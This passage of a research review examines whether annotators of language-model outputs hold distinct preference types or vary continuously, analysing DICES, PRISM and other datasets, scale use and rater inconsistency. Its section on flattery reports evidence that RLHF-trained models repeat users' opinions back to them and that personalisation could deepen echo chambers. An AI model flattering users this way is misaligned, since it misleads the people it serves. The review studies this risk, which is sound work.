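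They prove that a simplified, one-layer transformer will mispredict some new people's choices even with unlimited comparisons. This model averages a person's choices and multiplies the average by a fixed amount. Suppose someone has a weight of 4 on one feature and 1 on another, and each comparison varies one feature by one unit. If choices count as +1 or −1, the average is 0.96 for the first feature and 0.46 for the second. A multiplier of 2.2 correctly turns 0.46 into 1, but it turns 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4. If a new response gains one unit on the first feature and loses three on the second, the true reward difference is 4 − 3 = 1, but the model's estimate is 2.1 − 3 = −0.9, so it predicts the wrong choice.

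Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices aren't enough for this kind of adaptation, but their proof supports a narrower claim. Ordinary logistic regression can recover both weights from the same choices if there are enough of them, so the obstacle is the fixed multiplication. However, a full GPT-2 model also did much worse on people unlike those in its training data, so the problem isn't confined to the simplified version.

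Their solution is to add response times. Under the psychological model that Echenique and colleagues also use, dividing the average choice by the average response time gives a number proportional to the reward difference, which a fixed multiplication can handle. This improved predictions for new people on synthetic data and on choices between foods, but they didn't test it on language model responses. The proof averages over many people who share one reward function, so it relies on types, which a personal model is supposed to make unnecessary.

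### Few judgments and newcomers

Supporters of personal models accept that most people will provide very few comparisons, and their main reply is to ask better questions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the low-rank formula with signed weights. After each answer, their algorithm works out which weights are still plausible and generates a pair of responses on which those weights disagree most. If earlier answers show that a person likes brevity but not whether they like jokes, it offers two short responses, one of them funny. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones, and the researchers estimate that 10 to 20 answers are enough for a new user.

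This works only if the basis functions are already good, and learning those is a separate problem. Shenfeld and colleagues need several people to judge the same pair of responses, which rarely happens in PRISM, so they used language models to simulate users and supply 50 judgments per prompt. Bose and colleagues avoid needing shared pairs by using features from an existing reward model, but those features may omit whatever people disagree about.

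### Privacy, flattery and bounds

A method that doesn't ask for age or religion can still learn sensitive information about people. Someone who consistently prefers one side's answers about abortion has revealed a political view, whether the system stores it as a weight, a hidden vector or a list of past choices. Kirk and colleagues warn about profiling people without their consent, and cite a system that took "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker valued benevolence. Readable attributes like those in *Drift* would at least let people see and correct their profiles.

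Flattery is a more direct problem. If someone prefers answers that agree with them, an accurate personal reward model will favour agreement. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary RLHF already makes models repeat users' opinions back to them, and warn that personalisation could reinforce people's biases and divide society into echo chambers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that the benefits of personalisation may go mainly to people who are comfortable with technology.

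One reply is to personalise style but keep the same factual standards for everyone. Li and colleagues say that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety. This separation is hard to enforce through the weights, since a learned basis function may mix accuracy with tone, and a weight that can be negative could even reward inaccuracy. Putting limits on the responses themselves is safer.

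An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why limits are useful even for harmless tastes. They relabelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts so that three of ten annotators always preferred the shorter one. For those three, P-DPO learned to produce empty summaries. This is optimal for the simulated preference, and the researchers treat it as a success, but a real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary. Comparisons between ordinary responses give little evidence of how far a taste extends beyond them.

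Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of bounds. National or international rules set restrictions that nobody can change, the company providing the model may add its own, and users personalise within what remains. In terms of rewards, the system maximises a person's reward over the permitted responses only. Personalisation therefore can't fully settle disagreements about what a model should refuse to do, because people still have to agree on the first two tiers.

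### Outputs that everyone shares

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone. A city that uses a language model to draft its parking rules can't give each driver a different version, and a safety policy that varied with users' preferences wouldn't protect anyone from the users who wanted the weakest version. Personal reward models can represent how people disagree about these outputs, but choosing a single output requires some other way to settle the disagreement.

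A developer can still use personal reward models to make a collective decision, as Bakker and colleagues did with individual predictions in their experiment. The developer could average the personal rewards or maximise the lowest one without first sorting people into types, but would need a common scale or zero point for the rewards.

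## Do annotators' ratings fall into distinct groups?

A mixture model can fit ratings from annotators who form no distinct groups, so evidence for types has to come from something other than the model's fit. Demographic groups are the easiest to check. If people of the same age or race shared a reward function, developers could assign each annotator to a group by asking a few questions about their background.

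### Demographic groups in DICES

Prabhakaran and colleagues designed GRASP to find demographic groups whose members agree with each other more than with everyone else. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 75 percent of conversations safe and the rest unsafe. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on 37.5 percent of conversations. If they actually disagree on 30 percent, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.375 = 0.2, even though they give the same answer 70 percent of the time.

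The group association index is the agreement inside a group divided by its members' agreement with outsiders. An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. To check whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, keep the ratings fixed, and count how often the shuffled group gets a result at least as extreme.

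On DICES-350, neither age nor gender had a significant index on its own, and Latine annotators were the only racial group that did (1.14). Some combinations of race and gender stood out more:

| Group | People | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
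| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Testing this many groups will produce a few striking results by chance. After a correction for this, only the index for White men remains significant, and it is based on nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute it to these men's strong tendency to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one. White women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, as did Asian women, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the members of each group shared a reward function.

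The absolute levels of agreement matter more for the question of types. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, had an alpha of only 0.24. Careless answers, uncertainty or different standards could all produce such a low figure, but in each case we can predict little about a person's answers from their group. This can be true even when the index is high. In GRASP's second dataset, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated social media posts for offensiveness. The highest index was 2.2, for people over 50 in a region the researchers call the Sinosphere, but their agreement was only 0.137 among themselves and 0.061 with others.

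The choice of measure can also change which group looks most cohesive. Aroyo and colleagues report that Latine annotators agree most by alpha, but White annotators agree most when we count how many people give their group's most common answer. This is probably because a group that nearly always answers "safe" will agree often, and alpha discounts such agreement.

### How much demographics explain

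*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of demographic effects by fitting Bayesian multilevel models to 252 annotators' ratings of 1,340 conversations, the combined number of conversations in the two parts of DICES. The models account for how likely each annotator is to answer "unsafe" and how likely each conversation is to receive that answer, and estimate how far race, gender, age and education shift the ratings.

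Age had one of the clearest effects. Older annotators gave fewer unsafe ratings, with a reported odds ratio of 0.65 (95 percent credible interval 0.55 to 0.77). GRASP found nothing for age on DICES-350, but the two results are compatible because a generation can be more lenient on average without its members agreeing about which conversations are unsafe.

The effect of gender depended on race. Multiplying the reported odds ratios gives women about 0.6 times the odds of men among East Asian annotators, 1.3 times among White annotators and 2 times among South Asian annotators. Only the East Asian ratio differs clearly from the White one, because the interval for the difference between South Asian and White annotators is consistent with no difference.

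Some of the most striking estimates rest on only ten people, the Indigenous annotators. Homan and colleagues estimate that these annotators' chance of giving an unsafe rating rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extremely harmful ones, whereas for White annotators it rose by only 11 points. They also estimate that having no education beyond high school multiplied the odds of an unsafe rating by a further 3.1 for Indigenous annotators, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7.

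Homan and colleagues acknowledge that models with combinations of demographic characteristics predicted ratings about as well as those without. Even after the full model accounted for demographics, ratings varied nearly as much between annotators as between conversations, which ranged from friendly banter to extreme harm. So two people of the same race, gender, age and education could still differ greatly in how readily they call something unsafe.

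Demographics can matter much more for a particular conversation. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy percent of Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White annotators. A developer who looked only at average effects would miss this difference. But both percentages are far enough from 0 and 100 that race is still a poor guide to individual answers.

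Studies of images have also found real differences between groups, with heavy overlap. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, asked 630 people to rate the harmfulness of about 1,000 AI-generated images. Women gave higher scores than men, but a woman's score would exceed a man's only about 55 percent of the time. The figure was 57 percent when comparing Black annotators with White annotators, and 50.3 percent when comparing the youngest with the oldest. Narrower groups were more cohesive, with an association index of 1.38 for Gen Z Black annotators and 1.29 for millennial Black annotators.

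*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used the same images to examine whether higher scores from a group correspond to more severe harm. The link was weakest for Latine and East Asian groups when trained experts defined severity, but weakest for Black groups when the rest of the crowd defined it. A group can therefore look like an outlier because of the standard the analyst chose.

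### Clusters built from the ratings

Demographic labels are weak guides, so a better test is to group people by their ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this using short written descriptions of people's values. A language model writes a profile from some of a person's ratings, which might include "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior". A second model, the decoder, predicts the person's other ratings from that profile.

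They measure how much a profile helps by its usable information:

usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

One decoder is trained with profiles and one without, using half of the annotators, and both are tested on the other half. The loss is the average negative log probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. Repeating the comparison with demographics, or a sample of the person's past ratings, in place of the profile measures the usable information in each.

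On DICES-990, the loss was 0.668 with no information about the annotator and 0.563 with up to 16 of their past ratings. The past ratings therefore provided 0.105 of usable information, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct answer from 51 to 57 percent. All the demographic variables together provided only 0.002. This is compatible with the effects that Homan and colleagues found, because a real average difference between groups can be of little use to a decoder that was trained on about 80 people and has to predict ratings by people it has never seen.

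The clustering algorithm works as follows:

1. Take 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. For every candidate and every item, have the decoder predict the ratings.
3. Add up how badly each candidate predicts each annotator's ratings.
4. Choose K candidates so that the total loss is as low as possible when every annotator gets the best of the K. The algorithm replaces one profile at a time until no replacement helps.
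5. Assign new annotators to whichever of the K profiles best predicts a sample of their ratings.

This method resembles the hard assignment used for mixtures, but it uses a written profile instead of a reward function. Annotators don't need to have judged the same items, because the decoder can apply a profile to any item.

Sorensen and colleagues concentrate on the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings. OpinionQA contains about 10,000 people's answers to American survey questions, and the hate speech data contain 864 people's judgments of online comments. The moral judgments come from ValuePrism, where the "annotators" aren't people at all, because the researchers treated each value, right or duty in the dataset as one annotator. The figures below are shares of the usable information in a person's past ratings:

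| Dataset | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | A profile for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral judgments | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

The paper's text gives 51 percent for two clusters on OpinionQA, but the losses it reports imply 56 percent. A negative share means the clusters made predictions slightly worse.

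For DICES and OpinionQA, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that perhaps most annotators fall into one of very few "modes" of agreement. They are more cautious about the other two datasets, where either the algorithm missed the best clusters or the disagreement is harder to categorise.

The clusters provided more usable information than the best single demographic grouping. On DICES, two clusters provided 0.064 and country provided 0.002. On the hate speech data, four clusters provided 0.029, compared with 0.010 for how important religion was to the annotator. The difference was proportionally smaller on OpinionQA, where four clusters provided 0.109 and political ideology 0.091. All the demographic variables together provided 0.128 there, which was more information than eight clusters provided. This isn't surprising, because when OpinionQA annotators were split into two clusters, one consisted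 almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. On DICES, the clusters cut across every demographic group.

Eight clusters predicted DICES ratings better than a separate profile for each person did. This is more likely due to how the algorithm chooses profiles than to group descriptions being more accurate than personal ones. The language model writes each personal profile in one attempt, whereas the clustering algorithm tries 100 profiles and keeps the ones that predict well. Personal profiles from two smaller language models predicted DICES ratings worse than no profile at all. The result therefore reflects badly written profiles at least as much as distinct types of annotator.

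Sorensen and colleagues also clustered PRISM, the only one of their datasets in which people chose between chatbot responses. They used one comparison from each conversation, about 8,000 in total. Past choices provided only 0.009 of usable information, and the percentages of it "preserved" by two, four and eight clusters (131, 114 and 5) are noise. The clusters' descriptions are plausible, since some people like simplicity and others like nuanced, comprehensive answers, but the predictions are no good evidence that PRISM's annotators divide that way.

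### What a bell curve would produce

To check whether the success of a few clusters on DICES shows that types exist, we can work out how well clusters would do in a population without types.

Suppose annotators differ only in strictness, and strictness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Cut the population at the mean and describe everyone by the average of their half. The average of the upper half is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of the lower half is −0.80. The variance of these descriptions is

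0.80² = 2/π ≈ 0.64

So two groups account for 64 percent of the variance in strictness, even though the boundary between them is in the middle, where people are most concentrated. The best division into four groups has boundaries at −0.98, 0 and 0.98 and accounts for 88 percent, and the best division into eight accounts for 97 percent.

The shares for DICES were 60, 88 and 93 percent. A single smooth continuum would therefore produce nearly the same pattern. Two clean types would not, because two clusters would then keep everything and further clusters would add nothing. Four types could also fit, since the gain from four clusters to eight on DICES is small compared with the margins of error. The descriptions of the two DICES clusters are suggestive too. One describes tolerance of offensive language and the other sensitivity to harm, which sounds like two ends of one scale. (Whether strictness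 on that scale is a preference at all is a separate problem.)

Clusters capture less of the variance when people vary in several unrelated ways. If people vary along two independent and equally important dimensions, each following a bell curve, two clusters can divide them along only one direction and capture 32 percent of the variance. Four clusters, one for each combination of high and low, capture 64 percent. With five such dimensions, two clusters capture 13 percent. The low shares for hate speech could arise because people vary continuously along many dimensions, or because there are more types than eight clusters can represent.

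The comparison with a bell curve has a weakness, because Sorensen and colleagues measured predictive information and the calculation uses variance. The two are closely related when people differ only a little. If the average probability of answering "unsafe" is p and a person's own probability is p + d, then knowing that person's probability provides about

d² / (2 × p × (1 − p))

of information on average. Averaged over people, this is proportional to the variance, so clusters would keep about the same share of both. But people differ a lot on contested conversations, where the approximation is poor. The 100 percent mark on DICES is also only what the decoder could learn from 16 past ratings, and performance was still improving between 8 and 16. The close match with the bell curve may thus be partly a coincidence. It is still enough to defeat the inference from good predictions to types,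 because a population without types can produce good predictions from a few clusters.

### Telling types from a continuum

The most direct evidence for types would be a gap in annotators' estimated positions, with two crowded regions and few people between them. A smooth spread would not easily explain this pattern. But noise can hide a gap when each person gives only a few answers.

The two types from earlier choose the brief answer 75 and 25 percent of the time on comparisons that divide them. If one comparison in ten does so, PRISM's median participant made about two informative comparisons. With equal numbers of each type, about 31 percent of people would choose the brief answer neither time, 38 percent once and 31 percent twice. A histogram of these counts would have a single hump in the middle, even though everyone belongs to one of two sharply different types.

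Now suppose there are no types, and people's probabilities of choosing the brief answer are spread evenly from about 7 to 93 percent. The result would again be 31, 38 and 31 percent. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because the pattern of two answers per person is determined by the mean and variance of these probabilities, which are the same in both populations. Three answers add information about skew, but some pair of types can always match that too. An analyst needs at least four informative answers from the same person before the data can favour a continuum over two types. Even then, the difference in this example is small. If there were two types, 21 percent of people would choose the brief answer exactly twice out of four, compared with 23 percent if there were an even spread.

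Seven informative comparisons, roughly what the median annotator in Community Alignment would provide on the same assumption, make the difference visible:

| Brief choices out of 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 7% | 16% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| Even spread | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

The two types now produce a dip in the middle. This assumes the analyst knows which comparisons are informative and that those comparisons all divide people equally well, so real data would have to be better than these figures suggest to show the same dip. DICES-350 has the opposite problem. Its 350 ratings per person are enough to measure strictness accurately, but its 104 people make a sparse histogram.

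A second test is to fit a discrete model and a continuous one to the same judgments and see which better predicts held-out judgments. If there are three types, a mixture should improve until K, the number of types it allows, reaches three, and a normal distribution should do no better. If there is a continuum, the mixture should only slowly catch up with the continuous model as K grows. A two-type mixture may lose to a ten-dimensional continuous model because people differ in more than one way. A mixture with more types could also represent this, so a fair comparison should include larger mixtures. It also helps to score each model on whole sets of answers from new people, because the distribution of preferences in the population determines which combinations of answers are common.

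A third possible test is whether the clusters are stable. Finding the same two clusters in two random halves of the annotators does not show that they are distinct types, because dividing a single bell curve in two will also put the cut near the mean every time. It is more informative to split each annotator's judgments in half and check whether both halves place that annotator in the same cluster.

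If the scores from the two halves have a correlation of 0.8 and strictness follows a bell curve, about 20 percent of people will switch clusters, mostly those near the cut. With two equally common types and equally reliable scores, only about 4 percent will switch. Sorensen and colleagues repeated their experiment with five random divisions of the annotators, but their tables show how well the clusters predicted ratings, not how many people would switch.

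DICES would suit a direct comparison, because researchers have already analysed it under both assumptions. Homan and colleagues assume that individual tendencies to answer "unsafe" follow a bell curve around what demographics predict, while Sorensen and colleagues sort the annotators into two, four or eight clusters. Neither paper tests its assumption against the other's. The closest thing to evidence about the distribution's shape is still the single hump that Zhang and colleagues found in their five-country survey, and that finding concerns only two value dimensions.

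Tests of whether PRISM's annotators form distinct types or vary along a continuum are hard to find, and a failure to find types there could reflect the dataset's narrow range of responses. Zhang and colleagues tested whether four preference-learning algorithms could learn preferences for traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values from PRISM's first turns. Standard methods struggled, and the researchers attribute this to the similarity of the candidate responses. Community Alignment is more promising for a test of types, because its responses differ more and each annotator made over three times as many comparisons.

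## Are the differences preferences, or scale use and inconsistency?

A clear gap between two groups of annotators wouldn't prove that they want different things from a language model. One group might score more harshly, or click without reading.

### What cancels in a comparison

In the simple model of a rating, a score is the annotator's slope times the reward, plus the annotator's offset and some noise. When one person scores two responses,

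score of A − score of B = slope × (reward of A − reward of B) + difference in noise

Comparing two scores from the same annotator cancels the offset and anything else that moves both scores equally, such as a good mood or a dull topic, but it doesn't cancel the noise. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM scores were closer together in turns after the first, when both responses came from the same model, so noise can more easily reverse the order in those turns. The ends of the slider can also turn a preference into a tie. For example, a very lenient annotator who gives the worse response the top score can't score the better one any higher.

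Safety labels are given to one conversation at a time, so differences in annotators' strictness don't cancel out as they do when an annotator compares two responses. Aroyo and colleagues report that annotators in DICES-350 answered "safe" just over 60 percent of the time, "unsafe" 33 percent and "unsure" 6 percent. Suppose two annotators rank the conversations identically, but one calls the worst half unsafe and the other only the worst sixth, for an average of a third. They would disagree about a third of all conversations, and their Krippendorff's alpha would be 0.25, about the level that Prabhakaran and colleagues found within their most cohesive demographic group. Yet they would always agree on which of two conversations was worse. Strict and lenient clusters, like the two that Sorensen and colleagues describe in DICES, could also disappear if annotators compared conversations instead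 of labelling them.

All the annotators in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, so their ratings could show whether they differ only in strictness. If they do, strict annotators should flag nearly everything that lenient ones flag. Conversations that only the lenient annotators flag would point to a real difference in what people find harmful. Few pairs of annotators are likely to differ in strictness as much as the two in the example, so strictness probably doesn't explain all of the low agreement.

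Strictness still matters to a developer because a safety filter has to allow or block each response, and ranking responses from best to worst doesn't determine which ones to block. Strictness can also affect comparisons when one response is a refusal. Two annotators who agree about how risky an answer is may still disagree about whether a refusal is better, with the stricter one preferring the refusal.

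Annotators also differ in slope. Mishra and colleagues point out that some people use only the ends of a scale and others bunch their scores around a few values, so they judge an annotator's responsiveness partly by whether more severe content tends to get higher scores, regardless of the exact values.

### How much of the variation in PRISM is scale use

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated offsets and slopes for 1,394 PRISM participants. Raj trained a reward model on pooled comparisons, then fitted a line for each participant that predicts their scores from the model's rewards. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulled each person's slope and offset toward the population average, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

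variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of the estimate)

The standard deviation of offsets between people was about 11 points. If someone's ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average, the method's estimate is about 11 points above average after six ratings and about 18 after 46.

Compared with one line for everybody, a separate line for each person cut the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58 percent. Personal offsets alone cut it by 7.46 percent and personal slopes alone by 0.74 percent, so most of the gain came from knowing how high a person tends to score. Offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards at random, so this part of the gain doesn't depend on what the responses contain. When Raj tested the lines on whole conversations left out of the fitting, the gain fell to 5.88 percent, perhaps because people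 score everything in one conversation similarly. Some of the gain may therefore come from the conversation rather than the person.

Offsets weren't the main factor in every dataset. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The full method cut error by 9.66 percent on this dataset, but using only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse.

Calibration left the accuracy of pairwise predictions on PRISM at exactly 68.34 percent. A line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that participants share a ranking. Calibration improved the predicted probabilities of people's choices on average, although the typical comparison barely changed. Raj attributes this improvement to participants with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in a comparison, so the improvement should come from the slopes.

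The signs of the slopes are better evidence about types. Participants who wanted the reverse of what the pooled model rewards would have negative slopes, because their scores would fall as the reward rose. Only one participant had a negative slope after shrinkage, and at −0.33 it was close to zero, so PRISM probably contains no sizeable group of such participants.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because shrinkage pulls every participant's estimated slope toward a positive average. If the average slope is 10 and gets half the weight, a participant whose own ratings gave a slope of −8 would get an estimate of +1. Shrinkage could easily hide a few reversed participants who gave few ratings, but a large reversed group would be hard to miss, because it would increase the variance between people and thereby reduce the shrinkage.

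Types can also exist without anyone having a negative slope. Suppose all participants like accurate answers, but half prefer them brief and half prefer them detailed. The pooled model would learn to reward accuracy and ignore length. Both types would have the same positive slope but would choose differently between two accurate answers of different lengths. Raj's method would count their length preferences as noise.

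Such tastes may account for some of the 23 points of error that remain. Raj reports that P-GenRM, which assigns users to learned prototypes, cut error on left-out conversations by 8.13 percent, compared with 5.88 percent for personal lines. The prototypes may have captured preferences that a line cannot, but P-GenRM is also a different kind of reward model, which could instead explain the larger reduction.

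Raj interprets the variation in slopes as differences in values because it is much larger than rating noise would produce. But lasting differences in slope could also come from scale use. An annotator may have a shallow slope because they use a narrow part of the scale, or because they care about things the pooled reward leaves out. Tightly bunched scores would suggest the first explanation, while widely spread scores that the pooled reward predicts badly would suggest the second.

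Demographics explained very little of the variation in slopes or offsets. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender had a reliable effect, and only on offsets, where it explained 1.8 percent of the variance.

### When the same person gives a different score

The noise term covers whatever makes someone score the same thing differently on two occasions. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that sometimes the person has no underlying preference. It draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Converse called these answers *non-attitudes*. The paper distinguishes them from *constructed preferences*,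 which people form on the spot and which change with the wording, and from *measurement artefacts*, such as a high score from someone who didn't read the response.

Some people in PRISM and PluriHarms scored nearly the same thing twice. Their two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 percent of these pairs in PRISM and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 136 of about 683 pairs differed this much, but only 65 of the 136 had the same response as well as the same prompt. In the other 71, the responses differed, and the participant may have liked one more.

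The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores for four of them. In one of those four, for example, both prompts were about cruelty to a cat, but one was much more graphic. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2 percent of the time. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a reactor's safety systems. On the four unequal pairs, only 7.9 percent of judgments reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. Annotators may therefore be more consistent in which prompt they rate as worse than in the exact scores they give.

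The paper also reports a median inconsistency rate per annotator of 56.4 percent for PRISM. This seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 percent differed by at least 15 points. A pool that large probably includes different responses to a single prompt, which PRISM participants scored side by side. Someone who gives one response 80 and another 40 is expressing a preference, so the median is a poor measure of inconsistency.

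Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 57 percent of the cases to be non-attitudes, 32 percent constructed preferences, 9 percent measurement artefacts and one case a genuine but unsettled view. These percentages don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers left out smaller differences. The categories also depend on whether the researchers could imagine having a preference about the content, which is partly why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges count as non-attitudes.

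These figures imply that each score has a random error of roughly 12 points, assuming that a fifth of repeated scores differ by 34 points, the average for the inconsistent PRISM pairs, and the rest by about 7. In squared terms, that is about a quarter of the 23-point error left after Raj's calibration. The remaining error may include both personal tastes and ordinary differences in quality that the reward model missed. The estimate could be well off, since many of the repeated items were greetings.

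The inconsistency could instead be due to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators scored clear-cut prompts sensibly but gave very different scores to equivalent prompts. This makes habitual carelessness less likely, but it doesn't rule out a momentary lapse or a misplaced slider.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that many of these errors are systematic, because wording can push people in the same direction, so they won't average out as random errors would. The two reactor prompts, for example, had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. They accept that better noise models might handle such effects, and that RLHF works well in practice. They suggest possible reasons for this: the errors may be harmless in ordinary use, models may learn good patterns despite them, or evaluations may have the same flaws as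 the training data. They leave open how common the problem is.

To see whether inconsistency affects majority labels, the PluriHarms paper calculates an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. This is the variance of the annotator's scores within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of an equally large random sample of that annotator's scores. The paper reports that filtering out annotators with high ratios flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. However, its appendix reports only 17 flips, or 11.3 percent of the 150 prompts, when simulated panels of five came only from the more consistent half of annotators. It reports another 11 flips for panels from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent of the prompts, which is close to the 18.6 percent figure.

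The ratio may also make lenient annotators look inconsistent. Suppose one theme has five prompts with severities of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and another has five harmless prompts. Two annotators each apply a fixed threshold without error, giving 100 to every prompt above it and zero to the rest. The strict annotator, whose threshold is 4, has no variation within either theme, so the ratio is zero. The lenient annotator, whose threshold is 7, has a ratio of about 1.7 in the first theme.

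In PluriHarms, annotators with low ratios gave higher harm scores, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but permissive annotators could have high ratios because of where they set their threshold for harm. If so, filtering out annotators with high ratios would flip labels by making the panel stricter.

### When carelessness looks like a type

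A mixture model has no category for carelessness. It has to assign each person to a reward function, and a function that gives every response the same reward closely fits someone who clicks at random. Suppose four fifths of annotators share a reward function and choose the response it favours 90 percent of the time, while the rest click at random. If a random clicker picks the favoured response in five of ten comparisons, those choices are 165 times as probable under the flat reward function as under the shared one. Even after allowing for the rarity of random clickers, the odds are 41 to 1 that the clicker belongs to the flat type. Adding this type also improves the predicted probabilities of new choices, so the developer can't tell from a better fit that the "type" is only carelessness. Maxmin is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it ignores how rare a type is.

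A mixture model fitted to scores or safety labels can treat lenient annotators as a separate type. Converting each annotator's scores to comparisons removes the offset, but people who give most responses top marks will then produce mostly ties and may look indifferent. If one fitted reward function is roughly a positive multiple of another, the two types rank responses alike and differ only in the size of the reward differences. If a reward function is nearly flat, annotators of that type may be careless or have no preference.

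Reliability models, which go back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, treat these people as sources of noise. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each comparison has one true preference and give each annotator a reliability, which is the probability of reporting it correctly. If the language model being trained gives A a probability p of being the truly preferred response, an annotator with reliability η chooses A with probability

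p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)

They fit this by expectation-maximisation. The expectation step estimates the probability that each recorded choice is correct. Suppose p, the probability that A is better, is 0.9 and an annotator chooses B. That choice is 68 percent likely to be correct if the annotator's reliability is 0.95, but only 14 percent if it is 0.6. The maximisation step trains the policy with these probabilities as weights, so a choice that is probably wrong mostly trains the policy to prefer the other response. It also sets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their choices were correct.

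This makes sense if dissenters are careless, but it can suppress the preferences of a sincere minority. The table shows the results with unlimited data, assuming the shared preference leads people to choose the favourite 90 percent of the time. In the last row, half the comparisons are about accuracy and half are about length.

| Annotator | Chooses the shared favourite | Gives the same answer when asked twice | Reliability |
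|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the majority's taste | 90% | 82% | 1 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Has the opposite taste | 10% | 82% | 0 |
| Agrees about accuracy, has the opposite taste in length | 50% | 82% | 0.5 |

In RE-PO, a person who disagrees with the majority only about length gets the same reliability as a random clicker, even though this person chooses as consistently as the majority does. RE-PO learns nothing from the choices of anyone with a reliability of 0.5. A mixture could represent this person's taste, but it might also treat the random clicker's choices as a taste.

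Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 people. Most of the estimated reliabilities were near 1, but some were much lower, and this pattern persisted when the researchers changed the starting values. Adding reliabilities to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. The method can therefore be useful, but the gain doesn't show whether the people with low reliabilities were careless or had different tastes. Cao and colleagues also prove that the algorithm recovers the true reliabilities under ideal conditions, but the proof assumes that everyone shares the same preference.

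Repeated questions would separate the random clicker from the other three people in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. But measuring one person's consistency reliably takes 15 to 20 repeats, about as many comparisons as the median PRISM participant made. In a dataset like PRISM, a few repeats per participant could show how common carelessness is, but not which participants are careless.

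Consistent differences between annotators may not reflect different preferences. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. A mixture model could then separate annotators into two stable types when they want the same things from a language model but understood the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, and replacing abstract terms with concrete ones.

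## Does modelling types or individuals beat a pooled model on real people?

Modelling differences between annotators' preferences helps a developer only if a model can learn those differences. Researchers have tested this by checking whether information about a person helps to predict choices the model hasn't seen, and by asking people which model's answers they prefer. The gains over a good pooled model have mostly been small or absent. It is less clear whether this is because people mostly agree or because their disagreements don't show up in the data.

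### Removing the personal part of a reward model

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* fits shared weights and personal deviations from them, measures held-out accuracy, then sets every personal deviation to zero and measures accuracy again. If the deviations captured real tastes, accuracy should fall.

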